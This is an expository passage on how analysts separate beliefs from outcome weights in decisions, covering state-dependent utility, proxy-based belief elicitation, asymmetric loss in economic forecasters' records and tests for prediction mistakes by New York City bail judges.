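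Tsakas puts figures on a similar story. Guillain-Barré syndrome, a neurological disease, has left a man paralysed, and he may or may not recover within the year. His wife is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. With the policy she is $90,000 better off if he stays paralysed and $10,000 worse off if he recovers. Let a dollar be worth r times as much to her if he recovers. Her indifference then means that

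P(paralysed) × 90,000 = P(recovers) × r × 10,000,

so she puts the odds that he stays paralysed at r/9. If a dollar is worth the same to her either way, she thinks there is a 10% chance that he stays paralysed. If it is worth three times as much when he recovers, because they can then enjoy it together, the odds are 3 to 9 and she thinks the chance is 25%.

Savage admitted to Aumann that the problem was serious, but said he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along". He also suggested describing the results more fully. The surgeon's possible results would then include "$50 and my wife is alive" and "$50 and my wife is dead", each worth the same to him in every state. But Savage's method requires people to rank acts that produce the same result in every state. Under the fuller description, one such act gives the surgeon "$50 and my wife is alive" even if the operation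 has killed her.

Anyone who only wants to predict a person's choices can reasonably live with the problem, since every pair of probabilities and utilities that fits those choices gives the same predictions. But Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, argues that people often want to know a belief for some other purpose. An investor who consults a property expert about house prices wants his probability for her own decision, not to predict whether he will buy a house. If the figure he gives also reflects his stake in the market, it will mislead her.

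### Assumptions that restore identification

Savage's method works if money is worth the same to the person whatever happens. That is plausible for a meteorologist betting small sums on rain in a distant city, but not for someone whose own house may flood. The husband who enjoys everything half as much in one state as in another satisfies all of Savage's rules, so satisfying them does not show that the assumption holds.

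Payment by a proper scoring rule relies on the same assumption. Suppose a woman gives an event a 10% chance, and a dollar is worth three times as much to her if it happens. If her pay falls in proportion to her Brier score, she does best by reporting 25%. Tsakas says almost all published mechanisms for eliciting beliefs recover a probability adjusted in this way. An analyst can instead ask for the probability without paying for it, but must then trust the answer.

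Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind proposed in 1983 that the analyst should also ask about hypothetical choices with stated probabilities. Baccelli sets out a simpler theorem by Karni and Schmeidler. Suppose the surgeon who would enjoy everything half as much if his wife died is told to imagine that she has a 50% chance of living. He says that an extra $50 if she lives would then be as good as an extra $100 if she dies. This shows that a dollar is worth half as much to him if she dies. If his real bets show the same trade-off, his own probability must also be 50%.

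Similarly, an analyst could ask Baird what she would do if the chance of a flood were exactly 5%, then 2%, then half a percent. The probability at which she stops evacuating is her threshold, which gives her weights. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* also goes beyond the decisions actually on offer, recovering a unique utility from how people rank probability distributions over what would happen under each decision.

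The drawback is that people have to say what they would prefer if they held beliefs they don't hold. Some of the comparisons in the Karni–Schmeidler theorem are even stranger, because the two options come with different chances that the wife survives. Nobody can hold both beliefs at once while choosing, so these answers don't describe any choice the surgeon could make. Baccelli accepts this and argues that any complete solution must use preferences that go beyond choices. Even with those preferences, the theorem can't recover the exact belief of a husband who would no longer care about anything if his wife died, but it can show that he ignores money in that event because of grief, not because he is sure she will live.

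**Influence over the outcome.** Drèze, who began work on this in 1961, considered people who can affect the event they are betting on. An archer who will receive $100 if he misses the target can miss on purpose, so his bets are a poor guide to how good he thinks he is. But whether he tries to hit or miss shows which outcome he prefers, given the payments. Ordinary bets don't show whether a person wants a state to occur, because adding any fixed amount to all her utilities in that state doesn't change how she ranks bets.

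The method works only if the person has such influence. Baccelli points out that an expert on the economy has none, and officials can't stop the rain. Tsakas adds that the method does not work once the event has happened, even if the person has not yet heard the result.

**Responses to new information.** In Jay Lu's 2019 method, the analyst supplies information and records how often the person makes each choice. Baird and Nolan both evacuate 89% after the gauge's warning, so the size of their response does not separate them. But suppose the gauge gives that warning on 80% of flood nights and 10% of other nights. Baird, who thinks a flood has a 1% chance, expects a warning on 10.7% of nights, while Nolan expects one on 17%. The frequency of large evacuations could therefore separate them.

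In this example, the river determines how often warnings come, regardless of what the official expects. The frequency of warnings therefore measures her belief only if that belief is accurate, which is a questionable assumption about someone who may be making a belief error. Tsakas calls Lu's approach very promising and sees only one potential drawback, that it may need a large dataset.

Tsakas's own solution is to ask about a proxy, something related to the event in which the person has no separate stake. Suppose the paralysed man is unknowingly in a trial of a promising drug, with a 50% chance of receiving the drug and a 50% chance of a placebo. The analyst asks his wife how likely it is that he had the drug if he recovers, and how likely it is if he stays paralysed. The analyst can pay her for accurate answers to both questions. Each question holds his health fixed, so a dollar is worth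 the same to her whether he had the drug or the placebo.

Say she answers 80% and 40%. Let λ be the probability she gives to recovery for a man who may have had either treatment. Her two answers must average out to the known 50%:

0.80λ + 0.40(1 − λ) = 0.50,

so λ is 0.25. The probability that he has the placebo and recovers is 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05. Dividing this by the 50% chance of a placebo gives 10%, which is her probability that he would recover without the drug. The insurance choice then gives the weights as well. If she thinks that without the drug he has a 90% chance of staying paralysed, the odds are nine to one. Since those odds equal r/9, a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers. An analyst who had assumed that a dollar was worth the same either way would have concluded that she gave him a 90% chance of recovery.

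Tsakas's theorem starts from three conditions:

- The person has no stake in the proxy once she knows the outcome.
- Some result of the proxy, here the placebo, leaves her original belief unchanged.
- She accepts the known probability of the proxy, here 50%.

Given these, her belief is identified if and only if her conditional probabilities for the proxy are linearly independent across the states. With two states, this means her two answers must differ, as they do in the example (80% and 40%). If she thought the drug was useless, she would answer 50% to both questions, and every value of λ would fit.

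The answers also need to be precise. If she had said 45% instead of 40%, the same calculation would have implied that her husband had a 5.7% chance of recovery without the drug and that a dollar was worth about 149 times as much if he recovered.

An analyst without a drug trial can look for another proxy. Tsakas suggests a gene that half of all men carry and that affects only recovery. He also suggests telling the wife that a doctor has predicted recovery, but that there is a 50% chance the doctor is a charlatan whose diagnoses are pure noise. If she thinks recovery is unlikely, a prediction of recovery is evidence that the doctor is a charlatan, so the 50% has to be the chance after she has taken the diagnosis into account.

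Tsakas compares a proxy to an instrumental variable in statistics because both require an assumption that the data cannot verify, but let the researcher choose one that is easy to defend. Although his method uses only ordinary bets, it is consistent with Baccelli's claim that a solution must go beyond choices. Choices can at most refute the three starting conditions, never confirm them, so the analyst must also rely on her own judgment about what the wife cares about.

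### Weights from known probabilities

An analyst who assumes that a person's probabilities are correct can infer the person's weights from their choices. Keith and Mason did something close to this when they inferred the Melbourne forecasters' threshold from their hits and false alarms. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) studies the statistics of this approach, called *inverse decision theory*.

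In the main example, an emergency doctor decides whether to treat patients for a heart attack. The analyst knows each patient's probability of a heart attack, given the records and test results the doctor saw. The doctor's action threshold is the probability above which she treats patients, and it gives the ratio of her weights.

Laidlaw and Russell also work out how many decisions the analyst needs to see. To estimate the threshold to within ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, it is enough to observe

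ln(2/δ)/(dε)

decisions, where d measures how densely the cases cluster around the threshold. If the patients' probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, d is 1, and 74 decisions will put the estimate within five percentage points with 95% confidence. That margin is wide for a doctor with a low threshold, since 5% means a weight ratio of 19 and 10% means a ratio of nine. Getting within one point takes 369 decisions. If the cases near the threshold are ten times as sparse, it takes ten times as many. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no other method can improve on these numbers by more than a constant factor.

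Only uncertain cases, therefore, help us learn about people's values. Nobody would quarantine a traveller who has a negative result from a perfectly accurate test, so we learn nothing about anyone's values from the decision to let him go. If he has some symptoms and no test result, people will disagree according to how they weigh his freedom against other people's health. When every case is certain, d is zero near the threshold, and no number of decisions is enough to infer how people weigh the two.

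The doctor does not have to use all the available information. In a busy emergency room, she may go by blood pressure and heart rate alone. If the analyst knows this, he can calculate the probability of a heart attack from those two readings and look for her threshold on that scale. The formula for the number of decisions he needs stays the same. If he doesn't know which information she ignores, he can still find her weights under a further technical condition, but halving the margin of error may take four times as many decisions instead of twice as many.

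To infer an expert's weights from her choices, an analyst needs to know what sort of mistake she might be making. If he knows only that her decisions are nearly as good as the best possible ones, he cannot determine her weights even with unlimited data. If he wrongly assumes that her probabilities are correct, he will mistake a belief error for a preference. Suppose a doctor considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad as a needless treatment, but always thinks the odds of a heart attack are twice what they really are. She will start treating patients at a true probability of about 5.3%, and an analyst who assumes her probabilities are correct will conclude that she considers a miss 18 times as bad as a needless treatment.

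This matters for one use that Laidlaw and Russell propose, testing for unfair treatment. An analyst could estimate a doctor's threshold separately for patients with and without insurance. If the thresholds differ, the doctor may care less about a missed heart attack in one group, or may misjudge how common heart attacks are in that group. The analyst can rule out the second explanation only by assuming that the doctor's probabilities are correct.

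### What choices can still show

Even when an analyst can't identify anyone's probability, she can compare the beliefs of people who have the same weights. Suppose two officials, Adler and Finch, work under a policy that gives them the same weights, but the analyst doesn't know the ratio. On the same night, Adler evacuates half of his area and Finch evacuates 80% of hers. The log-odds of those fractions are 0 and 1.39. The weight terms cancel, so the difference comes entirely from their beliefs, and Finch's odds of a flood must be four times Adler's.

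The analyst still doesn't know how many percentage points separate Adler's and Finch's probabilities. If both consider a missed flood 99 times as bad as a needless evacuation, Adler puts the chance of a flood at 1% and Finch at about 4%. If the ratio is nine, their probabilities are 10% and 31%. When decisions are yes-or-no, the analyst needs more data, because he has to see each official decide under a range of costs or forecasts to find where each one switches. Conversely, if two people accept the same forecast, any difference in what they do shows how their weights differ.

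An analyst can also follow one person over time. Suppose Adler evacuates half of his area before the gauge's warning and 80% afterwards. If his weights have stayed the same, his odds of a flood have quadrupled. The warning is eight times as likely on a flood night as on any other, so it should have multiplied his odds by eight. The analyst can conclude that he reacted too little without knowing whether he started at 1% or at 10%. But she has to be sure that nothing else changed that evening. If the roads had become more dangerous since the first order, a needless evacuation would do more harm than before, and stopping at 80% might be the right response to the warning.

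## Economic forecasters with lopsided errors

Many economic forecasters miss in the same direction year after year, and some may do so on purpose. For example, a forecaster may guess low if she works for a manufacturer that loses more on unsold stock when a forecast is too high than on missed sales when it is too low. Economists have often taken such repeated errors as a sign of irrationality, since a forecaster who keeps guessing too low could be more accurate by adding a little to each guess.

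Here the forecaster's belief is a full probability distribution, for example over next quarter's growth, and her outcome weights measure how bad it is to forecast too high or too low. Unlike in the flood examples, the analyst has a long record of forecasts and outcomes. He can assume that her beliefs are correct, infer her weights from part of the record, and use the rest to check part of that assumption.

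### The best forecast when the costs are unequal

Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005), in *Estimation and testing of forecast rationality under flexible loss*, start from a series of forecasts and look for the loss function that would make it rational. Let y be the outcome, f the forecast and e = y − f the error, which is positive when the forecast was too low. In their family of loss functions, the loss is

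α|e|^p if the forecast was too low, and (1 − α)|e|^p if it was too high,

where α lies between 0 and 1. If α is one half, the two directions cost the same. If p is 1, the loss is *piecewise linear*, so a miss twice as large costs twice as much. If p is 2, it costs four times as much. Most older tests of rationality assumed squared error, which is the case with p = 2 and α = ½.

With piecewise-linear loss, the best forecast is easy to find. Let F(f) be the probability that the forecaster gives to an outcome below f, and suppose she raises her forecast by a tiny amount. For each unit she adds, she loses 1 − α more if the outcome falls below the forecast and saves α if it falls above. She has no reason to move further when the two balance:

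(1 − α)F(f) = α[1 − F(f)], so F(f) = α.

Her best forecast is therefore the *α-quantile*, the value she thinks the outcome will fall below with probability α. If over- and under-predicting by the same amount are equally bad for her, this is the median.

Suppose Keller's growth forecasts turn out too high 70% of the time. If her beliefs are correct, she is reporting the 0.7-quantile, so α is 0.7 and she treats forecasting too low as 0.7/0.3 = 7/3 times as bad as forecasting too high. If she treats the two errors as equally bad, she is reporting her median, which is at the true 70th percentile. If the true distribution is normal, her median is about 0.52 standard deviations too high.

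Mixtures of the two fit as well. If her belief is too high by d standard deviations but has the right spread, her forecasts will be too high 70% of the time whenever

d + Φ⁻¹(α) = Φ⁻¹(0.7) ≈ 0.52,

where Φ⁻¹(α) is the α-quantile of the standard normal distribution.

| α | Cost of too low ÷ cost of too high | Error in belief (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.52 too high |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.27 too high |
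| 0.7 | 2.33 | none |
| 0.8 | 4 | 0.32 too low |

As with Baird and Nolan, the record determines only the sum of the two terms, not the size of each. Keller could also be wrong about the spread. If α is 0.6 and her belief is centred correctly, but she thinks growth is about twice as uncertain as it is, she will again forecast too high 70% of the time.

### What the rest of the record can test

The error frequency is only one fact about Keller's record. If her beliefs are correct and her α never changes, every forecast she makes has a 70% chance of being too high, given everything she knew when she made it. So nothing she knew then should help to predict which of her forecasts will be too high. For any variable v that she knew at the time, the general condition is

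E[v × (1{e < 0} − α) × |e|^(p−1)] = 0,

where 1{e < 0} equals 1 if the forecast was too high and 0 otherwise.

Setting v to a constant gives an estimate of α. With piecewise-linear loss, the estimate is the share of forecasts that were too high. With p = 2, it is the share of the total absolute error from forecasts that were too high, so a few large misses can outweigh many small ones.

Every further variable adds a condition that the same α has to satisfy. Suppose Keller forecasts too high 90% of the time after a quarter of strong growth and 50% of the time after a weak one. Her overall rate may still be 70%, but no single α fits both kinds of quarter. Elliott and colleagues choose the α that comes closest to satisfying all the conditions at once, giving more weight to those measured more precisely. Their J-test then checks whether the remaining discrepancy is too large to be due to chance.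 With only the constant, some α always fits exactly, so there is no discrepancy to test.

The test cannot detect a constant error. If Keller weighs overprediction and underprediction equally but is always 0.52 standard deviations too optimistic, she will forecast too high 70% of the time, after strong and weak quarters alike. She will pass the test, and the analyst will wrongly conclude that her beliefs are correct and her α is 0.7. The test can detect an error that varies with information she had, such as reading too much into last quarter's growth.

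### The Survey of Professional Forecasters

The same three economists applied the method to American forecasters in *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (2005). They used the quarterly Survey of Professional Forecasters, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia maintains. Of the 512 people who had forecast the growth of nominal output (output not adjusted for inflation) between 1968 and 2004, they kept the 108 who had made at least 20 forecasts. Ninety of them forecast too low on average, and the mean error was 0.6 percentage points of annual growth. These counts come from the 2005 working paper; the journal version followed in 2008.

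With squared error (p = 2) and equal penalties for forecasts that are too high and too low, a rational forecaster should have an average error of zero. If the penalties are unequal, her average error should be (1 − 2α) times the average size of her misses. For example, if α is 0.4 and she misses by three points on average, her forecasts should be 0.6 points too low on average. An analyst who assumes equal penalties will take this for a mistake.

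Elliott and colleagues therefore ran the J-test twice on each forecaster with p = 2, first fixing α at one half and then estimating it from the data. They did this with each of seven sets of variables that the forecasters would have known, such as their own previous errors and recent growth. The table gives the lowest and highest number of forecasters who failed at the 5% level across the seven sets, with forecasts judged against early official figures for output.

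| | Forecasters | Failed with α = ½ | Failed with α free | Failures expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal output | 108 | 19 to 56 | 3 to 14 | about 5 |
| Real output | 48 | 13 to 30 | 2 to 10 | about 2 |

Most of the apparent irrationality disappears once the test allows forecasters to treat overprediction and underprediction as unequally bad. Some may remain, since 14 failures out of 108 is well above the chance rate. The result also depends on which figures count as the outcome. In a simpler test for bias that treats the two errors as equally bad, 10 forecasters failed when Elliott and colleagues used early figures for nominal output, but 29 failed when they used the fully revised ones.

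Elliott and colleagues warn that the test has little power when a forecaster has made only a few dozen forecasts. Forecasters who misuse information will often pass, so passing is weak evidence of rationality. The older tests can also miss belief errors, because a preference for erring in one direction can hide a belief error as well as imitate one. Elliott and colleagues calculated that a bias of 3.5 standard errors was virtually undetectable with these tests if the forecaster's preference was strong enough in the opposite direction.

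Most of the estimates of α fell between 0.3 and 0.5. At 0.4, the loss from forecasting too high is one and a half times the loss from forecasting too low by the same amount. Elliott and colleagues consider this modest and contrast it with the equity premium puzzle in finance, where economists can explain the historical returns on stocks only by assuming that investors are implausibly averse to risk. Estimates of α near zero would have made unequal losses a less plausible explanation for the forecasters' errors.

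But the belief error that fits the same data is also modest, so neither explanation is more plausible than the other. If outcomes are normally distributed, a forecaster who weighs over- and underprediction equally but is too pessimistic by only 0.16 standard deviations will also get an estimated α of 0.4.

Knowing who forecasters work for would help, because it is evidence about their preferences that doesn't depend on their errors. The Philadelphia survey keeps its participants anonymous, so Elliott and colleagues used the Livingston survey, which lists affiliations. They expected academics to have less reason to lean in one direction than people who forecast for a bank or a firm. The academics' estimates were closer to one half. At the 10% level, the test that treats errors in either direction as equally bad rejected none of the six academics, one of the 12 industry forecasters and six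 of the 15 bankers. Elliott and colleagues call this "by no means conclusive", because there were few forecasters and some had made as few as ten forecasts. The bankers may also have held gloomier beliefs.

Estimates of α also depend on what kind of number forecasters choose to give, which the Philadelphia survey doesn't specify. If growth has a long tail of bad outcomes, its mean lies below its median, so a forecaster who reports the median will be too high on average, even with correct beliefs and equal concern for errors in either direction. Some forecasters may have other aims. Elliott and colleagues cite work by Leitch and Tanner on commercial interest-rate forecasts, which did badly on squared error but predicted the direction of change well, and direction mattered more for trading profits. Others may shape their forecasts to impress clients.

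### How much of a loss function forecasts reveal

Elliott and colleagues can estimate the weights from a short record because they assume a loss function with only one unknown number. Lieli and Stinchcombe (2012), in *On the Recoverability of Forecasters’ Preferences*, ask what an analyst could learn without choosing a formula for the loss function in advance. They assume that the forecaster always minimises her expected loss, and that the analyst sees both her forecast and her whole probability distribution each time, so he doesn't have to infer her beliefs.

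Even so, he needs to see her forecast in a wide range of circumstances. If every distribution she faces is symmetric, her mean and median are the same, and he can't tell whether she minimises squared or absolute error. Lieli and Stinchcombe prove that with enough variation, he can recover almost any continuous loss function, up to its overall scale, as long as her best forecast when she is certain of an outcome is that outcome. The exceptions are rare in a precise mathematical sense, but they include the piecewise-linear loss.

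This is because a quantile depends only on the order of the outcomes. For any increasing function φ, we can measure the miss by the distance between φ(y) and φ(f) instead of between y and f. The loss changes, but the best forecast is still the α-quantile. Suppose α is 0.7, Keller forecasts growth of 3%, and the outcome is either 2% or 4%.

| Scale φ(y) | Loss if growth is 2% (forecast too high) | Loss if growth is 4% (forecast too low) | Ratio, low to high |
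|---|---|---|---|
| y | 0.30 | 0.70 | 2.3 |
| y² | 1.50 | 4.90 | 3.3 |
| −1/y³ | 0.026 | 0.015 | 0.57 |

A forecaster with any of these losses would make the same forecasts whenever growth is sure to be positive. So the claim that Keller's loss is 7/3 as large when she forecasts too low as when she forecasts too high assumes both that her beliefs are correct and that her loss depends only on the size and direction of the error. Without the second assumption, the ratio holds only for very small misses, and her loss from a one-point miss could even be smaller when she forecasts too low.

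Lieli, Stinchcombe and Grolmusz (2019), in *Unrestricted and controlled identification of loss functions*, revisit the original 2005 paper's application to government budget forecasts. They conclude that an analyst can't infer anything about the shape of the loss from the estimated α without complete trust in the piecewise-linear form. An analyst could defend that form by arguing that only the error matters, but they observe that this argument is typically missing from applications.

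Restricting the forecasts a forecaster can give sometimes helps identify their loss function. The mean is the best forecast under many loss functions, including squared error, so we can't tell these apart when the forecaster can give any number. Lieli and colleagues show that they can lead to different choices if the forecaster has to name an outcome that could occur, much as a stock analyst recommends buying, holding or selling. Loss functions for which the same quantile is the best forecast remain indistinguishable even with this restriction.

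With a yes-or-no event, the analyst only has to recover the action threshold. Lieli and Stinchcombe show how to bound that threshold even when the forecaster has private information. Suppose recessions follow 10% of the quarters in which employment rose, and a forecaster predicts a recession after 25% of those quarters. She predicts a recession only when she thinks its probability is at least her threshold, c. If her probabilities are correct, recessions must follow at least 0.25c of all these quarters, so c can't exceed 0.10/0.25 = 40%.

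Quarters in which employment fell can supply a lower bound. Suppose recessions follow half of these quarters and she predicts one after 30% of them. When she doesn't predict a recession, its probability is below c, so recessions can follow at most a fraction 0.30 + 0.70c of these quarters. Since they follow half, c must be at least 29%. Together, the two bounds imply that she considers a missed recession 1.5 to 2.5 times as bad as a false alarm. The analyst doesn't need to know what other information she used, but he still has to assume that she interpreted it correctly.

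### Weights that change, and forecasts of the whole distribution

A forecaster's loss from an error may depend on the state of the economy. *Testing forecast optimality under unknown loss* (2007) proposes a way to estimate losses that depend on other variables as well as the error, and obtains testable predictions by restricting how the quantity being forecast behaves. Wang and Lee (2014), in *Asymmetric loss in the Greenbook and the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, instead apply the 2005 method over a moving window of years to the Philadelphia survey and the Greenbook, which contains the Federal Reserve staff's forecasts. They find that both the direction and the degree of the asymmetry change over time.

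This creates a problem for the J-test, which treats a changing lean as evidence of irrationality. If α may differ after strong and weak quarters, values of 0.9 and 0.5 fit Keller's rates of 90% and 50% perfectly, and the difference between the rates is no longer evidence that Keller misreads strong growth. A change of direction could also come from beliefs that adjust slowly. A forecaster who takes several years to notice that trend growth has fallen will forecast too high for those years, and may then forecast too low after the trend recovers, even if her α never changed.

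An analyst could separate the explanations more directly by asking Keller for her whole distribution along with her forecast. If she forecasts 3% and gives a 70% chance that growth will fall below 3%, she is forecasting high on purpose. If she gives a 50% chance, she is reporting her median, and her record of forecasting too high comes from her beliefs. If she gives 60%, both contribute. The analyst can then compare her stated distributions with the outcomes to see whether her beliefs are accurate, provided she doesn't shade the distributions too.

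## Bail judges and the test for prediction mistakes

A judge who decides whether to jail a defendant before trial doesn't have to state a probability. In New York City, she is supposed to consider only the risk that the defendant will fail to appear in court if released. If she detains many people who would almost certainly have appeared, she may be overestimating that risk, or she may estimate it correctly but consider a missed court date far worse than a needless detention.

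If a judge's loss is *a* from a needless detention and *b* from a missed court date, her action threshold is again a/(a + b). A judge who considers a missed date nine times as bad as a needless detention should detain anyone whose risk is above 10%. The number of low-risk people in jail is therefore weaker evidence of a belief error than which defendants she detains and which she releases.

### Comparing judges with an algorithm

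Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained an algorithm to predict what defendants would do if released, then simulated letting it make the bail decisions. In one simulation, it reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime.

The main obstacle was that nobody knows what the detained defendants would have done if released. A judge may have jailed a man with a clean record because he seemed ready to flee. An algorithm trained only on the written records of released defendants will rate him low-risk. Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with this by using the nearly random assignment of cases, which gives strict and lenient judges similar defendants. They started with the people lenient judges had released and used the algorithm to select the riskiest for jail, until it had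 jailed as many as a stricter judge would. They could then compare the results with those of stricter judges, because they knew what everyone in the starting group had done after release.

General severity cannot explain a gain that leaves the jailing rate unchanged, because a severe judge jails more people but should still start with the riskiest. A special concern about violent crime or racial disparities is also an unlikely explanation, since Kleinberg and colleagues found that violent crime also fell in their simulations and that racial disparities could shrink at the same time. But a judge might have other aims, such as going easy on the young or avoiding blame. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that when an algorithm recommended leniency, lenient bail decisions rose by 50% in marginal cases. She suggests that the recommendation shields judges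 from blame if the defendant later commits a violent crime.

An algorithm can also outperform judges who all estimate risk correctly, if the judges differ in how much risk they accept. Suppose a strict judge jails anyone with more than a 10% risk of missing court, and a lenient judge jails only those above 40%. Each sees 100 defendants with a 20% risk and 100 with a 30% risk. The strict judge jails all 200 of hers, and the lenient judge releases all 200 of his, of whom 50 miss court. An algorithm that jailed the 200 riskier defendants and released the other 200 would jail the same number of people, but 40 would miss court. That is 20% fewer, although neither judge made a belief error.

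In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2022) argues that comparing pooled judges with an algorithm can reveal prediction mistakes only under strong assumptions. All judges must weight outcomes the same way and have the same private information, and their weights must not vary from one defendant to another. He therefore tests each judge separately.

### Releasing the riskier group

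Rambachan allows a judge to have any ratio of *b* to *a* and any private information, such as what she learns by talking to the defendant. Her weights may depend on some of the defendant's recorded characteristics, but he assumes the other recorded characteristics affect only her estimate of the risk. This assumption is called an *exclusion restriction* because it excludes those other characteristics from her preferences.

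For example, an analyst might let a judge's weights depend on age and the current charge, but not on the defendant's past record. Among defendants of the same age with the same charge, she then has a single threshold, t. She releases a defendant only if she puts his risk at t or lower, given everything she knows. If her beliefs are correct, the defendants she releases in any group will miss court at an average rate of at most t. Those she detains would have missed court at an average rate of at least t. Since t is the same for every group,

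highest rate among those released, in any group ≤ t ≤ lowest rate among those detained, in any group.

If the left-hand figure is larger than the right-hand one, no value of t fits, so no cost ratio combined with correct beliefs can explain her decisions. Rambachan also proves that if the inequality holds, a judge with correct beliefs would make exactly these decisions with some threshold and some private information. The two outer figures then bound her threshold.

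Judge Marsh has 200 defendants of the same age facing the same charge. Half have missed court before but have no convictions, and their risk is 30%. The other half have convictions but have always come to court, and their risk is 15%. Marsh releases the first group and detains the second.

| | Missed court dates | Needless detentions |
|---|---|---|
| Marsh's decisions | 30 | 85 |
| The opposite decisions | 15 | 70 |

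Releasing people with a 30% risk makes sense only if she considers a missed date at most 2.3 times as bad as a needless detention. Detaining people with a 15% risk makes sense only if she considers it at least 5.7 times as bad. No single ratio satisfies both conditions, and she would reduce both missed dates and needless detentions by detaining the first group and releasing the second. Private information doesn't explain her decisions either, because she treated everyone within a group alike and so didn't use anything she may have learned about each person in court.

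### Bounds on what the detained would have done

Most judges release some members of each group and detain others, so private information matters more. Suppose 30% of the people without convictions whom Marsh releases still miss court. Out of every 100 people with convictions, she now releases 60, of whom six miss court, and detains 40. If she is good at predicting who will miss court, those 40 could be riskier than the people without convictions whom she released.

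With no limit on what the 40 might have done, all of them could have missed court. Rambachan shows that any set of decisions then passes the test, because the judge might have foreseen exactly who would miss court.

Judge Pell's cases provide an upper limit on how many of the people Marsh detained would have missed court. The shift rota gives the two judges similar defendants. Out of every 100 people with convictions, Pell detains only five, and 11 of the 95 he releases miss court. If he had released everyone, between 11 and 16 would have missed court. The same range must apply to Marsh's defendants with convictions. Six of hers missed court after release, so between five and ten of the 40 she detained would have done so. That is at most 25%, which is below the 30% among the people she released from the other group. Her decisions therefore fail the test, whatever she learned in the courtroom.

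If only three of the 60 had missed court, as many as 13 of the 40 (32.5%) might have. Marsh would then pass the test. Her threshold would lie between 30% and 32.5%, and her private information could explain why she jailed people from the safer group.

Marsh and Pell may differ in their weights and in how well they assess defendants. The analyst only has to assume that the two judges see similar defendants, not that Pell would release everyone Marsh would release.

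Other evidence suggests that private information seldom makes judges' decisions more accurate. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations and found that 90% of them did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. But a judge may override for reasons unrelated to prediction, so this result could reflect how she weighs outcomes as well as what she believes.

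### New York City's busiest judges

Rambachan applied the test to arrests in New York City between November 2008 and November 2013. His main sample has about 569,000 cases and 265 judges, who released 72% of the defendants. He tested the 25 judges with the most cases, who each heard at least 5,000.

Even 5,000 cases are too few to compare every kind of defendant. The recorded characteristics, even when reduced to yes-or-no values, produce 134,062 combinations, and the whole sample has only about four cases for each. Rambachan therefore trained a model to predict failures to appear, using only defendants whom other judges had released. He divided each judge's defendants into ten bands of predicted risk. If the judge has one threshold and correct beliefs, the inequality must hold across these bands too.

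Given one released defendant who missed court and one who appeared, the model ranks the first as riskier only about 69% of the time. Poor predictions mainly make the test less likely to detect a judge's mistakes, because the test still uses what the defendants in each band actually did, along with bounds from the most lenient fifth of judges.

Some judges will fail by chance when an analyst tests 25 of them, so Rambachan also reports the results after a correction for this.

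| Characteristics that may affect a judge's weights | Judges who failed, out of 25 | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 (48%) | 6 (24%) |
| Race | 12 (48%) | 6 (24%) |
| Race and age | 12 (48%) | 5 (20%) |
| Race and felony charge | 14 (56%) | 8 (32%) |

There is good reason to let race affect the weights. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) attributes about two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants in New York City to discrimination, and finds evidence that racial bias is part of it. When race may affect the weights, the test compares only defendants of the same race, so a judge doesn't fail just because she is harsher to one race.

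More judges failed the test when the felony charge was added to the characteristics that could affect the weights, even though allowing more characteristics should make decisions easier to explain. This is probably because Rambachan grouped the defendants differently for that version, which changes how easily the test detects a violation.

The journal version, Rambachan (2024), also gives the figure of at least 20% of judges, which is a cautious lower bound for the 25 busiest judges. The other 240 had less practice and may have done better or worse.

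### The direction of the mistakes

The same records give some information about how a judge's beliefs go wrong. Suppose that she thinks the odds of a missed date in some group are k times what they really are. She detains a defendant when k times his true odds exceeds a/b. An observer who knows the true risks will see her acting at a threshold T, where

(1 − T)/T = k × b/a.

If the judge has the same weights for two groups, b/a cancels when we divide one group's equation by the other's. This leaves the ratio of the two values of k, which compares her belief errors in the two groups.

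Marsh's observed threshold is at least 30% for people without convictions and at most 25% for people with them. So (1 − T)/T is at most 2.33 for the first group and at least 3 for the second, and the ratio of her errors is at most 2.33/3, or 0.78. People without convictions have higher odds of missing court, but the ratio she perceives between the two groups' odds is at most 78% of the true ratio. Like Adler with the river gauge, she reacts too little to the evidence.

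Rambachan compared the lowest and highest bands of predicted risk for each judge who failed the test. Wherever the data were informative, the ratio was below one, meaning that these judges acted as if the safest and riskiest defendants were more alike than they are. Each judge's largest violation involved defendants in the two lowest or two highest of the ten bands. For at least three-quarters of the judges who failed before the correction, the largest violation also involved Black defendants.

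### The Crime Lab report

*Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024), a University of Chicago Crime Lab report, gives the same failure rates as the table above. It uses the same data and method, so the matching rates are not a replication. The report is more useful for its variations on the test and its cautions.

In one variation, Rambachan and Ludwig count a new arrest as well as a missed court date, and at least 64% of the judges fail. This figure is hard to interpret because a judge who follows the rules and considers only missed dates may release people likely to be arrested again, even if she predicts both risks correctly. When they instead treat missed dates, non-violent crime and violent crime as separate outcomes, at least 20% of the judges fail. They also replace the bounds from random assignment with direct assumptions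 about how much riskier the detained are than the released, and many judges still fail.

New York changed its bail rules substantially in 2019. Rambachan and Ludwig leave open whether the results apply to decisions made since then.

### When an excluded characteristic matters to the judge

The test depends on the exclusion restriction. Suppose Marsh considers a missed date three times as bad as a needless detention when the defendant has convictions, but only 2.3 times as bad when he has none. She might think that jail does less harm to someone who has been there before. Her thresholds are then 25% and about 30%, and her decisions are consistent with correct beliefs. She would fail the test because of a preference that the analyst had ruled out.

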